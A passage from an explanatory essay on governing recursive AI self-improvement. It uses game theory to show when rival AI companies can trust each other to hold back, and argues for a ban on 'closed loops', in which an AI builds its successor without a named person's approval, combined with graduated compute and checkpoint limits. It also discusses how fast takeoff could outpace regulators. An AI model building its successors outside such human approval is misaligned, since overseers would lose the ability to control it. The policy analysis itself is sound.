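| 1½, not adding up | Each loses ½ | That player loses ½, the other loses 1½ | Copies what it expects the other to do |

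If neither goes ahead, both get zero. When the damage is ¾ and adds up, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by going ahead whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither did. A promise is not enough, because each player gains ¼ by breaking it. A law could deter them with an expected penalty of more than ¼. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty for those caught would have to be more than ½.

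When the damage is 1½ whether one or both players go ahead, both can hold back without any penalty, as long as each trusts the other enough. A player that goes ahead loses ½ whatever the other does, while one that holds back loses 1½ if the other goes ahead and nothing otherwise. Holding back is therefore better if the other's chance of going ahead is below one in three. For damage of *d*, the cut-off is 1 − 1/*d*, so at 10 units a player should hold back unless it is at least 90% sure that the other will go ahead. If a disaster would be bad enough, even fairly poor verification might suffice.

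Conitzer compares this situation to two neighbours in a duplex that might be extremely flammable. A candle on either side could burn down the whole house, so once one neighbour lights some, the other may decide to enjoy candles too. They could reach this seemingly crazy outcome gradually. Perhaps both have always lit tiny candles, and one day the shops sell only large ones. AI companies are similarly used to everyone pushing ahead, and may expect this to continue when the next step is much more dangerous.

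Conitzer observes that people could make the decision sharp by defining a clear red line. This is a good argument for a ban on closed loops, because both companies would know when to stop relying on habit and check what the other was doing. Under a gradual limit, there might be no clear point at which to do this.

The game has only two identical players, who choose once and agree about the damage. Real companies may disagree about the damage more than about anything else. A company that puts it at ¼ will go ahead however much it trusts its competitor, unless it faces a penalty or has a reason to change its mind. In a slow takeoff, a company could risk holding back at first because it could see a competitor break an agreement and respond, but in a fast one it might find out too late. A fast takeoff therefore makes an agreement more valuable but also harder to keep.

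### Combining a ban with graduated limits

A law could combine a ban with graduated limits. It could ban closed loops by requiring a named person to approve each new model before it works on its successor, and impose checkpoints, waiting periods and compute limits on the work that remains legal. The limits would slow the approach to a closed loop, and the ban would apply where progress might become too fast for regulators to keep up.

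A ban and graduated limits each cover a weakness of the other. A ban alone would do nothing about companies that accelerate dangerously with people still in charge, and graduated limits alone could fail if the last few steps happened faster than officials could act. The logs and reports that companies keep for the graduated limits would also help inspectors notice when someone was close to breaking the ban.

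Suppose, with invented numbers, that unrestricted development would cause 100 units of expected harm, 40 before anyone closed the loop and 60 afterwards. The ban prevents 70% of the later harm. The graduated limits prevent 50% of the earlier harm and 20% of the later harm. If the two work independently, the harm left over is:

| Policy | Before a closed loop | After a closed loop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
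| Ban alone | 40 | 18 | 58 |
| Graduated limits alone | 20 | 48 | 68 |
| Both | 20 | 14.4 | 34.4 |

Adding the graduated limits to the ban prevents another 23.6 units of harm, so the limits are worth adding if the delayed benefits and paperwork they cause amount to less than that. Adding the ban to the graduated limits prevents another 33.6 units. Using both policies is better than using either alone when the harm each one additionally prevents is greater than its drawbacks.

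That won't always be true. If almost all the harm came after a closed loop, the graduated limits would add little to a ban that worked. If secret laboratories meant that the ban prevented only 10% of the later harm, the ban would add just 4.8 units to what the graduated limits prevent. It could easily do more harm than good if it pushed more work into those laboratories. Using both makes the most sense when harm could arise both before and after a closed loop, and inspectors have a reasonable chance of catching violations.

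Nobody knows how fast takeoff will be, so governments should probably start by setting the lower limits for a fast one. In the earlier illustration, a company at 26% was already well past the starting points for the exponential and S-shaped curves. A government that took those curves seriously would put a default-off checkpoint in place without waiting for another reading. It could loosen the limits later if experiments showed that extra agents soon stopped helping, or that better AI added little to research productivity.

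Deciding in advance when to lift the ban would be much harder. At an October 2026 event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine any reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with suggestions, from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to deeply understanding how to align more advanced AI. Conitzer thinks the suggestions differed so much because people were imagining very different outcomes. Some pictured a stronger version of today's AI, while others pictured systems whose thinking people couldn't follow at all.

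Legislators are unlikely to do better with a short list in a bill. They could instead keep the ban until they vote to lift it, and use what they learn from the graduated limits in that vote. Anthropic expects that full recursive self-improvement could arrive "sooner than most institutions are prepared for". A ban passed before then would change very little about how companies work today, so the graduated limits would have to start at the same time.
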